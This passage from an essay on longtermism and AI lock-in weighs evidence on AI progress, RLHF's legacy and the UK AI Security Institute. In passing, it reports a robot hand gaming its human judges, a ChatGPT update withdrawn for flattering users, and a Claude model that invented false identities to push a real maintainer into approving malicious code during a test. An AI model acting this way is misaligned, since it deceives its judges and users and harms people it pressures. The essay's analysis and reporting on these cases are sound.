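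This process can easily fail even if each stage is likely to succeed. If the first stage lasts 10 years and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, it takes 17 stages to pass a million years. Leaders with a 90% chance of getting through each stage would get through all 17 only about 17% of the time. Even this assumes that the yearly risk roughly halves from one stage to the next, since each stage is twice as long. To have a good chance of completing every stage, the leaders also need the risk per stage to fall. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, their chance of completing all 17 stages rises to about 81%, and later stages barely reduce it. Leaders who learn from experience and face fewer rivals might manage this, but ten years of secure power does not guarantee it.

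### Hanson's and Karnofsky's doubts

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He argued that immortality is not enough to produce stable values or a takeover of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software does not age, but it stops working properly over time and people keep altering it. Hanson thought MacAskill was relying on a sudden takeover like the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he was sceptical of such scenarios. He added that any power ruling Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

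The aliens matter least here, because a longtermist would still care about an effect that lasted a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly answer the point about changing values with their resets and supervision, but they don't answer the point about takeover, because they assume a dominant institution and ask what it could do. MacAskill suggests that a defensive advantage could also produce stability, but he acknowledges that past advantages of this kind, such as castles, were temporary.

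Hanson also warned that efforts to avoid bad lock-in could cause it. MacAskill had suggested limiting competition between countries so that humanity had time to reflect on its values. Hanson replied that any authority strong enough to do that might also be strong enough to impose its own values permanently. Well-meaning campaigners might therefore fail to foresee that they were helping to build the kind of institution they feared.

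Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to lock-in. He later called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* and said he was far from confident in it. He expected technology to reduce many sources of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited knowledge of what their people are doing. Competition between societies worried him more, because advanced societies could still attack one another. This competition might end if one country gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easy to defend. It might also continue indefinitely and favour the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, regardless of what anyone wanted.

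Karnofsky thought most of his case would survive without lock-in, because this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. But he accepted that billions of years of unpredictable developments would then follow. In that case Garfinkel's objection still applies, because shaping the transition is of little use to a longtermist if the results don't last.

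### From future lock-in to leverage today

If lock-in becomes possible, the people with the most leverage will be those who hold power at the time. It doesn't follow that anyone has much leverage now. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even a small fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state makes stability likely eventually. If that chance were 0.1%, the probability of lock-in would be about 63% within 1,000 years, but only about 2% within 20.

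The length of the wait matters because the effects of what people do today have to last until it ends. If each effect had a 1% chance of being disrupted each year, about 82% of effects would last 20 years, 13% would last 200, and only about one in 23,000 would last 1,000. Garfinkel's pessimism about a thousand-year handover would therefore be justified even if it ended in permanent lock-in.

MacAskill thinks the wait is probably short. In the Forethought essay, he cited Metaculus forecasts that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. He also thought it likely that someone could already reach lock-in escape velocity. He even suggested that the American founders may turn out to have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on their liberal ideas. But the founders could not have foreseen that AI might make those ideas permanent, and their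 success would still depend on how American leaders chose to use it.

Most people alive today will not control the first AGI, and whoever does may discard the laws, safety methods and moral ideas they inherit. Anyone arguing for acting now has to identify something that people can change today and explain why those in power at the moment of lock-in would keep the change.

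## What AI development since 2018 shows about early influence

In his London talk, Garfinkel said he did not expect an irreversible handover of control to machines "anytime soon", unless things went badly wrong or took a surprising turn. The eight years since then give some evidence about how much time is left and whether small groups have been able to change anything.

### How fast AI is improving

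The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade.

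METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too large.

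Progress was already fast around the start of METR's comparison period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, around the same time. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply recovering from a slow period.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work without payment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw test scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't verify much of the report, including METR's guess that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

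That guess matters because better models might speed up the research that produces the next ones. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so with fixed computing power, four times the labour only doubles the rate of discovery. She thought discoveries were coming two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times the labour. She raised her estimate to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

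The extrapolation may well fail. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects AI to help it make two years' worth of progress in one. Zinner pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, and had written a day earlier that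 its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models at that time was low.

### Less time to wait, but no better steering

Faster progress weakens one version of Garfinkel's objection, that it is too early to act. If the decisive period is close, more of what people do now will last until it arrives.

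METR did not measure how close that period is. A model can become much better at mathematics and programming without anyone giving it permanent control over anything. Garfinkel also allowed for rapid progress when he doubted that irreversible decisions would come soon, so the speed-up alone does not prove him wrong.

It also does not show that anyone can steer the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. At the time, METR was partway through the work that found his own company had doubled its pace. A few weeks is too short to judge whether his appeal worked, but Anthropic's policy shows why steering is difficult. It recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot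 commit to following them unilaterally". Like the first farmers' neighbours, a company that holds back alone may lose ground to its rivals.

People close to the technology have also struggled to predict its pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic has admitted that it recognised a past acceleration only after it had happened. These misses are a bad sign for plans that depend on knowing how AI will affect politics or society, though nobody needs an accurate forecast to prefer safe AI to unsafe AI.

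### The case for slower change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a more gradual transition, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI as a tool that society adopts over time rather than as something like a separate, superintelligent species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

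Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone living before the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers. This suggests that Garfinkel's Englishman, who could not have directed the technology, would have done better to try to help growing towns cope with disease or sudden unemployment. Garfinkel could still ask whether any of that would have made a difference centuries later.

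By November 2026 models had improved enormously, but Narayanan and Kapoor still expected AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026). In that paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the three called advanced AI transformative and wanted evidence on whether it could improve itself. They called resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence.

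The benefits of resilience are fairly easy to foresee, because better protection against cyberattacks or pandemics would help in many different futures. They may not last, though, because defences need constant upkeep.

How far this view supports Garfinkel depends on whether an irreversible event would require the rest of society to adopt AI first. Changes to employment, medicine and courts probably would, and the comparison with electricity is convincing for them. But an AI system could escape its developer's control and cause irreversible harm without wider adoption. Anthropic already uses AI throughout its own research, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against an accident at the company.

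### Learning from human feedback

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Paul Christiano was the first author, and Amodei was a co-author. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down precisely, which they saw as a step towards safety. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised whatever that model scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

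OpenAI then applied the method to language. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year, and other companies adopted it for their assistants. The few people who developed it, many of them worried about safety, had changed how the industry trained its main product.

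Someone else would probably have developed the method eventually. Brad Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents on human ratings in the late 2000s, other researchers had used comparisons before 2017, and any company hoping to sell a chatbot had a strong reason to make it follow instructions. The safety researchers probably sped up the method's development by an unknown number of years.

The general idea of training models on human preferences has lasted nine years, but the techniques have changed quickly. Companies now also train models on feedback from other AI systems and on problems with answers that a computer can check.

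The sharpest disagreement is about whether safety researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did more good than harm. Critics argue that by making language models pleasant to use, the researchers helped set off the commercial race that followed ChatGPT and left less time to solve harder problems. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He accepted that it had sped up commercial AI somewhat, but thought the effect was small because developers could have got much of the same benefit in other ways, such as training models to imitate good answers. He also thought researchers needed experience with simple methods before they could build better ones.

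If Christiano is right that companies could easily have found a substitute, the research did less harm, but it also made less difference to how assistants behave. The remaining benefit is mostly what safety researchers learned from it, which is hard to measure.

The method also has a known flaw: it rewards systems for looking good to the people who judge them. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that had learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. In 2025, the company withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. The researchers had foreseen this kind of failure. They are much less likely to have foreseen a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that product is the main reason people still disagree about whether the researchers helped.

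The paper may turn out to matter less than its authors' later careers. Amodei and a co-author, Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's filing, its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Entering the field early gave a few people influence over one of the leading developers, though it also added another competitor to the race. If the decisive period comes soon, that influence is worth more than a head start on one technique.

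### The UK AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with a strong emphasis on building national capability and using AI in public services. In June it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". He recruited technical researchers to study extreme risks, and in November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

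Several of its senior staff came from the small field that Garfinkel described in 2018. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had helped found the organisation Garfinkel now runs. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked on human feedback for language models at OpenAI.

Britain would almost certainly have acted on AI without the early advocates. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and ministers had promised the money before they appointed Hogarth. It is less clear that ministers would have created a body whose researchers test models for catastrophic risks, given what they had emphasised in April. So the early advocates probably influenced the institute's purpose more than its existence.

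The institute survived a change of government in 2024. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. It still tests advanced models, and METR lists it as a partner. But it is only three years old, and the 2025 changes show how easily ministers can alter its purpose.

The institute's long-run benefit is uncertain. The government gave it no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model, so its findings help only if developers or ministers act on them. In 2023 more than a hundred organisations and individuals complained that the government's AI safety summit was neglecting present harms to workers and the public. Testing can also create risks. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account that, during a test by the institute, a Claude model invented false identities to press a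 real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2017 paper or without Hogarth in 2023, so any estimate of what these people changed rests on judgement. Both cases are also well-known successes, and a fair sample would include safety papers that nobody used and campaigns that ministers ignored. Even a perfect record of eight years would provide little evidence about the distant future. Garfinkel warned in his talk that people trying to influence it would get very weak feedback, because "the long-run future hasn't happened yet".

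### A larger field

AI safety is much less neglected than it was in 2018. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work. Garfinkel put the number at fewer than a hundred in 2018, but he counted only people with very long-term effects in mind, so the estimates are not strictly comparable.

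An extra person usually adds less as a field grows, because the first people take the most promising projects. If the value of a field's work rises with the logarithm of its size, an extra person adds about one-eleventh as much in a field of 1,100 as in a field of 100.

A larger field makes each year of work a smaller share of the total effort, but a shorter wait for advanced AI can offset this. If 100 people have 40 years to prepare, they do 4,000 years of work in total. If 1,100 people have four years, they do 4,400. An extra year of work is almost the same share of the total in both cases, even though the second field is eleven times larger. But early researchers could recruit and train the people who came after them, an advantage that newcomers lack.

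Someone choosing a career in 2026 therefore can't rely on the field being small, as Garfinkel's audience could. They need to know which problems within it still have few people working on them, and Kapoor and colleagues would suggest resilience.
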